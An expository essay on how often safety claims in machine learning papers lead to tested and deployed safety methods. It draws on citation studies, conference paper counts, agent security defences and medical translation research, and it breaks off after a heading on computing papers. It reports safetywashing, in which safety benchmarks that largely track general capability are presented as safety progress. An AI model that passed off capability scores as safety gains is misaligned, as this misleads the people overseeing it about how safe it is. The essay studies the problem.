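# How often safety motivations in machine learning papers lead to safety work

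## What counts as a safety motivation and as follow-up

Many machine learning researchers give AI safety as a reason for their work, even when the work is about something else, such as a cheaper way to train a model or how a model stores facts. The reason often comes near the end of the paper, in a sentence to the effect that the result "could inform safety research". *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives this phrase as an example of a vague suggestion. The question is how often somebody then builds a safety method from the result, tests it, and applies it to a model that people use.

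As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how often safety motivations in machine learning papers lead to safety work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* sorts conference papers by topic and leaves citation analysis to future work. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* scores several hundred pieces of safety research on whether they needed the most advanced models, but not on whether anyone later used the research. The closest study is *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), which compares the types of defence that researchers propose for one kind of AI product with the types found in 21 actual products. It does not trace any single paper into a product.

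The field also has no routine process that would show how often safety motivations lead to safety work. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) studies the social benefits that machine learning researchers promise, and finds no mechanism that holds anyone to account when the benefits of mainstream research fail to appear. Any answer therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, which is easy to misread without fixed definitions.

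### Models, papers and system cards

A model is the program that training produces. Most of the models discussed here are language models, which produce text. A model consists largely of weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as numbers for the strength of the connections inside the network. Training adjusts these numbers step by step. Because people don't choose them by hand, nobody can tell why a model gives a particular answer just by looking at them. Interpretability is the research that tries to explain this, often from the computations inside the model.

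Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where other researchers review each submission before the organisers accept or reject it. A citation is a reference in one paper to an earlier one. A system card is a report by a developer, meaning a company that trains and releases models, on the tests, risks and safeguards of one of its own models. Anthropic (2026), for example, keeps a public page that condenses its system cards into summaries of capabilities, safety evaluations and deployment safeguards. System cards are useful here because a developer may record in them which safety methods it used.

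A capability paper's main result is that models perform some task better or more efficiently. An analysis paper's main result is a finding about how models behave or work internally. A safety paper is mainly about preventing, detecting or measuring unintended behaviour. The borders between these categories are not sharp. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all", and Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, see no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research.

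ETO, a project that tracks AI research with the help of CSET's analysts, counts a paper as safety research only if safety is its main subject. A short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated paper is not enough, so a capability paper that ends with a paragraph on safety doesn't count. A general gain in accuracy or efficiency probably doesn't count either, even though accuracy affects reliability somewhat. ETO ordinarily counts work on explaining AI systems as safety research, so an analysis paper can be counted as safety work before anyone has used it to make anything safer.

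### Three strengths of safety motivation

A safety motivation is a statement in a paper that its result will or could make AI systems safer, more transparent or easier to oversee. Some of these statements commit researchers to much more than others. Suppose researchers discover a pattern of numbers that appears inside a model when it misreports a document a user has given it. If they write only that the finding will help to make AI more trustworthy, that is a passing mention. If they write that a developer could build an alarm that detects the pattern and warns the user, that is a named use, and a reader can check five years later whether anyone built the alarm. If they build the alarm themselves and report how many errors it catches and how often it goes off when there is no error, that is a tested use.

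Orgad and colleagues rate interpretability research on concreteness, meaning how precisely a paper describes an action, and validation, meaning how much evidence it gives that the action works. These scales fit this division well. A passing mention is low on both, a named use is concrete but not validated, and a tested use is high on both.

Any count of follow-up should separate safety motivations by strength, because almost any later use of a result could be seen as fulfilling a passing mention of safety. A vaguely motivated result can still be useful. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that certain layers of a language model work like a lookup table. They place it among work that recommends no specific action, but it pointed later researchers towards methods for editing what a model has stored.

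A safety motivation here is a statement in the paper, whatever its authors' private motives. Some researchers mean it and others add it because they expect reviewers or funders to like it, but the wording may be identical. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes "safety by association", in which research from safety teams or famous safety researchers gets the safety label by default. Readers supply that label, so it doesn't count as a safety motivation. Implicit claims don't count either, because two readers must both be able to find a statement. Kou and colleagues would include them, and may be right that even purely theoretical papers can carry implicit claims of social benefit.

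### The five steps of follow-up

Follow-up work is later work that uses a paper's result for the safety purpose the paper named. Orgad and colleagues report that research on induction heads, a mechanism by which language models pick up patterns from earlier in a text, directly influenced the design of Mamba, a newer type of model. The purpose of that use was to build a better model, so it would not fulfil a safety motivation. Many results can improve both safety and general capabilities, so *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers a template in which authors explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities.

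Follow-up comes in five steps, which the invented alarm can illustrate:

1. Cited: a later paper on misreporting mentions the pattern in its survey of earlier research.
2. Used in a safety method: another group builds an alarm that watches for the pattern.
3. Tested against simpler alternatives: the group checks whether the alarm catches more errors than a second model that just reads the document and the answer.
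4. Tried on a leading model: a developer runs the alarm on its newest model as an experiment.
5. Deployed: the developer's system card records that the alarm runs on the model in service, or that its readings entered into the decision to release the model.

A method can fail at the third step. Orgad and colleagues point to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which plain instructions and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering a model's behaviour. Developers can also skip a step by deploying a method that nobody has compared with a simpler option.

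A safety method counts as deployed if a developer documents using it on a model in service or in deciding whether to release one. Anthropic's analysis of a Claude model's internal computations during a safety audit, which Orgad and colleagues list as a success, qualifies if the audit informed the decision to release the model. This definition doesn't require evidence that the method made the model safer, which is harder to establish.

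### Citations and unpublished use

Citations are the easiest of the five steps to count and the least informative. Researchers cite a paper for background, for its method, or to compare results, and normally only those who cite it for its method use it. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) conducted a large-scale study of citations to interpretability and analysis papers in language research. According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, other researchers do cite these papers, but in most citations they don't credit the papers with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model.

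Citation counts can also mislead when a paper has a safety motivation. Kou and colleagues observe that researchers can cite the promised benefits in older papers to gain authority and funding, even where those benefits never arrived. A high citation count may therefore reflect the popularity of a paper's promise.

Follow-up can also be undercounted, because some use of research is never published. Delaney and colleagues reviewed 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they warn that such a review misses work the companies keep private. Companies may do so because a result that makes a model safer could also make it more capable and so help a competitor, because details of a defence could help an attacker, or because staff don't want to go through the process of writing a paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that companies increasingly keep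 their research findings internal.

Documented deployments therefore give a lower bound on the deployment rate. The true rate is not necessarily much higher, because secrecy also hides failures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to release stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards. A safety method that a company tried and dropped may have as little public documentation as one it uses every day.

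### Papers or lines of work

Even with perfect records, the rate of follow-up would depend on whether we count papers or lines of work, which are groups of papers that develop one method or idea. For example, a hypothetical field might have 1,000 papers, all with a safety motivation, divided evenly among ten lines of work. One line leads to a deployed safety method, and the engineers who built the method cite five papers from that line. The rate of follow-up is then 10% if we count lines of work (1 in 10) and 0.5% if we count papers (5 in 1,000).

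Both figures are correct, though they differ by a factor of twenty. The lower one seems more relevant to a reviewer assessing a single paper. But it undervalues the other 95 papers in the successful line, some of which may have corrected errors or ruled out dead ends without being cited by the engineers. The higher figure suits a funder choosing between programmes, but it overvalues any individual paper in them.

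How broadly a category is defined also matters, and Wang and colleagues provide figures for this in their comparison. They studied the security of agents, systems in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. They examined 59 papers and 21 products as of April 2026 and sorted the defences that involve users or their intentions into five types.

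| Type of defence | Papers | Products, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the files, tools and networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Approval by the user while the agent works | 5 | 15 |
| Rules for the agent's behaviour | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels on data and tools | 8 | 0 |
| Automatic checks of each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Three of the five types (60%) are in use. Narrower categories show less adoption. Four of the 13 papers on rules propose rules that change while the agent is running, and Wang and colleagues found no product with such rules. One of the five approval papers describes a system that interrupts the user only for risky actions. In the paper's own tests, the system stopped every targeted attack and reduced usefulness by 2%. No product in the sample has adopted it, although OpenAI's Codex does something similar.

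The scores of zero are uncertain too. Wang and colleagues relied on public documents, and they excluded data labels that Salesforce applies inside its platform because users never see them. Someone who asked only whether a company uses labels of any kind would have given Salesforce a one.

### Counterfactual contribution

Even if the engineers did cite those five papers, they might have built the same method without them. A paper's counterfactual contribution is what would not have happened without it. Orgad and colleagues include this test in their definition of an action, which is a decision that people make in response to an insight and would not otherwise have made.

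Products can use a method that papers propose even if those papers contributed little to them. Of the 21 agent products, 14 let someone set rules for the agent, and 13 papers propose ways of doing so. But Wang and colleagues believe that the product teams arrived at their defences independently, through experience with their own users. If so, the papers may have contributed almost nothing to those 14 products. The evidence for independence is thin, since it consists mainly of the fact that so many teams arrived at similar defences. A shared source would produce the same pattern, and the permission systems and firewall rules long used in computer security are an obvious candidate.

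References, system cards and code can show that others used a paper, but one has to infer what would have happened without it. It helps to know whether a rival group reached the same result soon afterwards, or whether the developer already had its own version. A comparison group of similar papers without a safety motivation would also help. The inventors' own account is weaker evidence. One commenter on the online post *A rocket interpretability analogy* doubts that interpretability has yet made any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities, and would not rely mainly on the papers that introduce a technique to settle the question, a caution that also applies to contributions to safety.

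Relying on system cards can also understate a paper's contribution. If a paper shows that a promising alarm is useless, it may save a developer a year of work, but a system card is unlikely to mention it. Perhaps more often, a paper makes a finding available sooner. If a second group would have found the same pattern eight months later, the first paper's counterfactual contribution is making it known eight months earlier.

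## What machine learning papers claim about safety

Nobody appears to have counted the machine learning papers that give safety as a motivation, and that number is needed to work out how often such motivations lead to safety work. The nearest figures come from studies of the benefits that papers promise to society in general, and from counts of papers that are mainly about safety. These sources show how researchers phrase such promises, and how much the phrasing depends on what a conference asks for.

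### Highly cited papers up to 2019

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, took the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and annotated more than 3,500 sentences by hand. Among other things, they recorded how each paper justified its choice of project, and in particular whether the reasoning ever got beyond a technical problem to something society needs. They sorted the papers on a scale with four levels:

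| Treatment of societal need | Papers |
|---|---|
| Does not mention one | 68% |
| States one, but does not justify the connection | 17% |
| States one and somewhat justifies the connection | 11% |
| States one and rigorously justifies the connection | 4% |

The study's headline figure of 15% is the sum of the last two rows. The top level, "rigorously", required only that a paper discuss its link to society in as much detail as papers usually give to technical implications, whether or not the annotators found the discussion convincing. Even so, only four papers reached it. Of the 32 papers that named a societal need, 17 did not explain how the research would help to meet it, which puts them close to what the previous section called a passing mention.

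The levels are partly a matter of judgement. Two annotators independently rated 40% of the papers. On the two scales for societal effects, their agreement was 0.60 for justification and 0.79 for possible harms, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The result on harms is still hard to dispute, because 98 of the 100 papers didn't mention any possible negative effect, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it.

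These papers mostly justified their work by qualities valued within machine learning. Birhane and colleagues found that 96% appealed to performance, 84% to efficiency and 77% to novelty.

Societal need includes goals unrelated to safety, such as a better method for reading medical scans, but it can also miss some safety motivations. If a researcher writes that a method makes models more robust, meaning less likely to fail on unusual inputs, and doesn't mention society, an annotator could reasonably treat that as a technical goal. The share of papers in this sample with safety motivations could therefore exceed 32%, though a much higher figure would be surprising. The sample also doesn't represent ordinary papers, because the researchers deliberately chose influential ones, and it ends before the rapid growth of safety research in the 2020s.

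### The compulsory statements of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its potential broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future effects on society, both good and bad. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and authors whose work was theoretical could simply write that they foresaw no such effects.

Authors had little idea how reviewers would use their broader impact statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the conference's guidance was inconsistent. According to one page, reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but according to another, they might reject a paper on ethical grounds. The paper also cites a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. Most respondents spent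 less than two hours on the statement, and those who ran the survey described the general attitude as nonchalant.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the broader impact statements from all 1,898 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020. Their mean length was 169 words and the median was 138. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out. That figure is partly a judgment, because 74 short statements were ambiguous and the researchers counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The rate would have been 11% if they had counted all of the ambiguous statements and 7% if they had counted none.

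Opting out was much more common in some subjects than in others. A quarter of the papers on theory did so, as did 24% of those on optimisation, the study of how to adjust a model's numbers during training, compared with 2% of those on applications. The people who develop the general methods behind many capability papers, such as faster training procedures, are far removed from any particular use of their work, so any safety benefit they promise will tend to be vague.

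Authors also used more positive words than negative ones. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms and found that statements averaged 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative", and 1.3 related to "strength" and 0.6 related to "limitation". Safety was a common theme, along with privacy, fairness and robustness. But these word counts don't show whether an author promised that a method would make systems safer or warned that it might make them less safe.

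Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements for meaning. They coded them in random order until new ones added little, which happened after 300. Some authors were specific. One group worked through its method's consequences for parole decisions, and others described effects that had already occurred, such as the energy used to train their models. Other authors were vague, listing fields where their work might be applied without explaining what it would do there. Some statements mentioned only benefits, despite the instructions.

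Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors described effects on society, such as increased surveillance, while others described effects on technical systems, such as increased robustness. Technical effects can matter to society. For example, a more robust self-driving car could have fewer accidents. But they found that authors didn't always make that connection. When a paper leaves out the safety purpose, a reader checking for follow-up has to supply it.

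In the sample that Birhane and colleagues read, 98% of papers didn't mention possible harms. A year after the last of those papers, about 90% of NeurIPS authors wrote something about the effects of their work. The samples aren't strictly comparable, since one contains only highly cited papers, but researchers' concern for society can't plausibly have grown that much in a year. The obvious explanation is the rule requiring authors to discuss these effects. A sentence about safety in a 2020 NeurIPS paper is therefore weaker evidence of what its authors meant to do than the same sentence in a 2019 paper, which was written before the rule.

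The requirement for a separate statement lasted one year. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the organisers of NeurIPS 2021 concluded that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and replaced the statement with a checklist. Alongside questions about reproducibility and good scientific practice, the checklist included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" It had no question about benefits, although by 2024 it covered positive impacts as well. ICML made an impact statement compulsory in 2024, and its template included a sentence that authors who saw nothing to highlight could copy word for word. A study that compares safety motivations across years or conferences would have to account for these changes.

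### Counts of safety papers

More recent studies cover far more papers because they use a language model to read them, but the model reads much less of each paper.

One count covers the 55,794 papers that three major machine learning conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR) accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes using its title and abstract, and classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). Most of the rise came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%.

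Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did a similar count to study how safety research treats racism. The count covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on the ethics of AI. A language model first screened the titles and abstracts and kept 3,172 as possible safety papers. It then rated safety in each as a side note, one goal equal to others, or the primary goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which safety was a side note, which left 2,182, or 3.1% of the total.

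The two counts give very similar figures for safety's share of accepted papers: 1.5% in both for 2023, 4.2% and 4.0% for 2024, and 6.1% and 6.4% for 2025. This agreement is only limited evidence that the figures are accurate, because the counts overlap heavily in the papers they cover, use language models from the same developer, DeepSeek, and define safety in nearly the same way. Both definitions mainly cover highly capable systems that might pursue the wrong goals, escape control or help people do serious harm.

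The numbers change a great deal under a different definition of safety. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap!*, a 2026 study by Roytburg and Miller that also treats robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety topics. Roytburg and Miller labelled 1,882 papers in the larger collection as safety. Silva and Oduro's screen had put 27% of these under safety, 31% under reliability and explanation, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics.

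Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety because it roughly matches the one in AI companies' policies that commit them to act when a model becomes dangerous, and because it excludes ordinary gains in reliability. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition from an older research agenda on machine learning safety, which includes those gains. The narrow definition is probably better for studying where companies' attention goes. The broad one has an advantage for studying follow-up, because a paper on how well a model estimates its own uncertainty may have a safety motivation, however it is classified.

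The main problem remains because both definitions, like ETO's, leave out capability papers that mention safety only in passing. Even a model set up to flag such mentions would miss most of them, because its input is only titles and abstracts. Birhane and colleagues also read introductions, discussions and conclusions, so they could catch claims that an abstract leaves out, but they covered only 100 papers.

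The 990 papers that Silva and Oduro dropped are a mixture of borderline cases, so 990 is not a count of papers in which safety is just decoration. The screen had already removed papers whose main focus lay elsewhere, and Silva and Oduro had instructed the model to keep doubtful cases. The rating was also the study's least reliable label. A second language model gave the same rating in 85% of cases, but because most papers pass, two raters would often agree by chance. After a correction for chance, agreement was 0.46 on the same kind of scale as before.

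Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three machine learning conferences, 1,743 date from 2025 or 2026. Three quarters of the papers have therefore had less than two years in which anyone could build on them, test the result and deploy it. A low rate of follow-up across the whole set would mostly reflect how recent the papers are. A fair measurement would compare papers of the same age, but the three conferences accepted only 114 safety papers in total from 2019 to 2022.

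Safety papers have also become less likely to have a verifiable link to an established safety organisation or funder. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had one. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose text was available did, or 16%. This may be because concern about safety has spread through the field or because the label has become more useful to people who would have done similar work anyway, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

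### Research on systems in use

Silva and Oduro also recorded what kind of evidence each safety paper relied on, judging by its abstract. Of these papers, 94% used automated measurements and 38% analysed the inside of a model. Only 0.8%, about 17 papers, drew on evidence from systems that people use, compared with 4.8% in AI ethics research.

The 0.8% figure describes where a paper's evidence came from at the time of writing, not how much safety research reaches deployment. A method tested only in a laboratory may be in every major product three years later. The figure shows that safety researchers rarely report on the fifth step of follow-up themselves, so readers will seldom learn from another conference paper whether a published method works in deployed products.

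The abstracts often don't state a purpose either. In 37% of the safety papers, the abstract describes no harm, and only 11% mention harm to people or social groups. As with passing mentions, this makes it hard to check whether safety work followed, although the introduction may state the purpose.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help identify 1,178 of them, or 12%, as work on safety and reliability. This share is much larger than in the conference counts, partly because the paper's definition includes reliability and the effects of products after release.

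They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses or with problems that arise once a product is on the market, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and false statements by models. After they divided credit for joint papers among the institutions, 67 company papers (4% of company output) and 217 university papers (6%) matched. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, the software that checks a model's inputs and outputs. The researchers describe moderation as a widely deployed safeguard, so there seems to be little published research on one of the methods most likely to be used in real products.

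The search can miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones. Its medical terms were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about patients. It would also match a laboratory experiment on how persuasive a model is, even if the experiment had nothing to do with a product in use. Both percentages could easily be off by a factor of two, but not by enough to make research on released systems a large part of the total.

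*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* attributes the gap largely to commercial incentives, since companies have little to gain from publicising the faults of products they sell, and to a preoccupation with catastrophic risks from the models themselves. Access is also an obstacle, because the companies hold the records of how people use their systems and university researchers mostly can't see them. A university group that wanted to track how its own method is used in a product would have the same problem.

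### Whether a better safety score means a safer model

Many researchers support a safety motivation with a number, usually an improved score on a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks). Whether this shows a tested use, the strongest kind of motivation, depends on what the benchmark measures. *Safetywashing* reports that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely measure a model's general capability.

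The researchers gave a set of models 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the results on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted sum of results that varies most between models. Each model's capability score is its value for this weighted sum. For the 26 models trained to chat or follow instructions, the score accounted for about 71% of the variation in all 12 tests.

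Next they ranked the models by capability score and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the models' ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In the table below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a model needs to do | Correlation with capability |
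|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long texts (used in research on supervising models that outperform people) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Give the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat people alike regardless of age, gender and race | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuse harmful requests in spite of tricks in the wording | −0.31 |
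| Sycophancy | Resist repeating the user's own opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The general ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first four benchmarks in the table correlate with general ability at least as strongly as the ability tests correlate with each other. The researchers call any correlation below 0.40 low. That threshold is sensible with only 26 models, because a correlation has to reach roughly 0.39 in either direction before chance is an unlikely explanation. The values for Discrim-Eval and jailbreaks are therefore consistent with no relationship.

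The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject of the test. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence, and another answers 90% correctly and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. In the simplest version of the score, where lower is better, the first gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second does far better on a supposed test of calibration only because it answers more questions correctly. Among the language models in *Safetywashing*, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure of calibration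 error alone.

The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a technique as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else. The correlations it reports show that this is easy. A developer could raise the scores on QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. A larger model is one of the simpler alternatives that a safety method has to beat at the third step of follow-up.

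The correlations between safety benchmarks and capability don't show how often people present capability gains as safety progress, or whether they do it on purpose. *Safetywashing* suggests that good publicity tempts companies and grants tempt researchers, which is plausible, but it has no data on either. It does give an example, which involves BBQ, a test of social bias with two kinds of question. In the ambiguous kind, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. In the other kind, the text contains the answer, so a model mainly has to read well. BBQ includes these clearer questions for comparison, and scores on them have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but Google DeepMind reported those scores as a safety result.

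*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a later paper by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), supports the point about BBQ. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. They also found that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a model. But safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models quite differently. Some of these benchmarks may be faulty, or their designers may have meant different things by the same word. Either way, a researcher who improves a score on one test of a safety property can't assume that scores on another would improve too.

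Correlations of this sort can also be unstable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. When they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When they scored models only on the share of safe records correctly recognised as safe, the correlation was 0.16. This second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, and it fell as they added more. Results from 26 models are more reliable than results from nine, but they could still change as more models are tested.

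A more basic objection is that a property can improve with general ability and still matter for safety. If a more capable model makes fewer mistakes when it summarises a patient's records, the patient is safer, even if the model has also improved at unrelated tasks such as algebra. On this view, a capability paper may have an honest safety motivation.

*Safetywashing* is compatible with nearly all of this because its argument is about priorities. It argues that if a property improves whenever developers train better models, it will improve anyway, so people who want to make a difference to safety should work on something else. The paper adds that general ability makes some dangers worse. The same progress that makes a model more truthful also gives it more knowledge about biological weapons, so a gain on one safety benchmark doesn't mean that overall risk has gone down.

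Their argument assumes that the correlation will last. A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online post that summarises the paper, observed that the more capable models tended to be newer and may have had more safety work put into them. If so, the correlation would partly reflect the success of safety research, and it would be perverse to use it as a reason to stop that research. One of the researchers replied that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical starting point. According to the post, TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to capability among weaker models.

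A correlation of 0.81 means that more capable models usually rank higher for truthfulness, but the best of them may still not be truthful enough for a hospital, and may not become so before hospitals start to use it. Research that makes models truthful enough two years sooner could be worth a lot, even if larger models would eventually have reached that level.

An individual paper can avoid the dispute fairly directly by holding the model fixed. If a method raises one model's TruthfulQA score without changing its general ability, then general ability can't explain the gain. *Safetywashing* accepts that such comparisons can isolate a safety improvement, but doubts that researchers will keep using them once a benchmark becomes popular. It cites work on whether image-recognition models can handle corrupted pictures, where early researchers proposed measures that corrected for general ability,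 but later papers gradually returned to measures that didn't.

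## Medical papers that promised treatments, and the same study for machine learning

Medical researchers, unlike AI safety researchers, have gone back to old papers that promised a treatment and counted how many of those treatments reached patients.

### The fate of 101 promises

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, identified 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. The articles came from six leading journals of basic science, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*. The researchers then looked for randomised trials, which assign patients to a treatment or a comparison by chance, and for licensed use. This was the position in October 2002, about twenty years after publication:

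| Outcome | Promises, of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licence for clinical use | 5 |
| Extensive use | 1 |

Most of the promises failed early, as 74 had not led to a published randomised trial. More time would probably not have helped much, because technologies with no published human study after 10 to 12 years rarely got one later. Another large drop came near the end, where 19 technologies had a favourable trial but only five had a licence.

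Ioannidis writes in *Materializing research promises* that many investigators would blame a rate this low on the process for getting discoveries to patients, but he suggests that basic scientists may often have made their claims too soon. A low rate in machine learning could likewise mean that developers are neglecting useful safety research or that the research isn't useful.

Industry involvement in the original paper was the strongest predictor of testing in humans. When an author worked for a company, testing came about eight times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 19. Ioannidis infers that companies mostly develop research they took part in from the beginning. But companies may also have joined the projects that already looked closest to a product, in which case an industry author indicates good prospects rather than causing them.

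We also can't assume that the best candidates move forward. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) cites a comparison of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human testing had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that didn't.

### Cancer papers that announced breakthroughs

Waters and Prasad (2021), in *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?*, did a similar study of cancer research. They searched for papers from 1999 to 2009 that mentioned cancer together with "highly promising", "groundbreaking", "landmark" or "breakthrough", and kept 88 papers on treatment or prevention, excluding randomised trials. When they checked in June 2020, a matching therapy had come into use for 17 papers (19.3%). Only eight papers (9.1%) matched a therapy that helped patients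 live longer. Those eight correspond to five approvals, with a median survival gain of 2.8 months.

The 19.3% is nearly four times the share of licensed technologies in the 2003 study, but the two figures measure different things. Besides early laboratory findings, Waters and Prasad included small human trials, reviews and commentaries, some of which described treatments that were almost ready. In five of the 17 successful cases, approval came less than a year after the paper. One of these was a newsletter item about a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer, with "FDA approval anticipated" in its title (the FDA is the American drug regulator). Companies had already done years of testing by then.

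Without those five papers, the rate is 12 of 83, or about 14%. A two-year cut-off would remove two more and leave 10 of 81, or about 12%. This correction may make the rate slightly too low, because it keeps all 71 failures in the denominator, including any that were also close to approval when the papers appeared.

Waters and Prasad also matched papers to treatments loosely. They count a 2003 paper on how the drug angiostatin impairs healing of the colon as a success because regulators approved bevacizumab, a different drug that also attacks the blood supply of tumours, about five months later. The developers of bevacizumab can hardly have relied on that paper. Three papers on dendritic cells, a type of immune cell, all count as successes because of a single prostate cancer treatment. Waters and Prasad also give a rate by distinct claim, 12 of 70 (17.1%), but they still count a claim as a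 success if any drug of the same broad class was approved. Their result is therefore closer to a success rate for lines of work than for papers.

Therapies again succeeded more often when industry was involved. Regulators or doctors adopted the therapies in 5 of the 11 papers that reported industry funding and in 6 of the 59 that reported none. Waters and Prasad couldn't assess funding for the other 18. The gap remains without the nearly finished treatments (4 of 10 papers compared with 5 of 58), but there are too few papers to tell how large it is.

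### Follow-up studies with other samples

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2003 study on newer basic research, but several groups have followed treatments that they didn't select for promising language. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of these studies, covering 367 therapies from 122 systematic reviews of animal research. Among the 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% had reached some human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. The therapies that reached these stages took a median of 5, 7 and 10 years respectively. The first two percentages are probably too high for animal research as a whole, because the reviewers all set out to compare animal and human results and so had a reason to choose treatments with human results.

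Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, followed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in rodents and other small animals, published from 1990 to 2010. They found that 20% had progressed to human trials. They then classified 83 drugs by what regulators had decided, and the rate of success varied enormously with the definition:

| What counts as success | Drugs, of 83 |
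|---|---|
| First drug of its kind, approved for the injury tested in animals | 3 (3.6%) |
| The above, plus approvals for that injury with caveats | 7 (8.4%) |
| The above, plus approvals in only some countries | 12 (14.5%) |
| The above, plus approvals for a different condition | 41 (49.4%) |

For safety motivations, the equivalent of the last row would be a result that a paper recommended for safety but that others used to make models faster. Entwistle and colleagues regard 3.6% as the true success rate of new therapies. But the 83 drugs come from studies that had already led to human trials, so the success rate for all therapies tested in animals would be even lower.

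The nearest equivalent for machine learning in medicine is *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, a review of 1,263 studies of AI for intensive care. Only 24% of the studies tested a model outside the setting where it was developed, and 2% integrated a model into clinical practice. The review grades each study by the stage it reported, so it doesn't show how many of the models were later used in hospitals.

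### Suggestions for future work in computing papers

Two groups have followed up a different kind of statement in computing papers: suggestions for future research. They arrived at very different rates.

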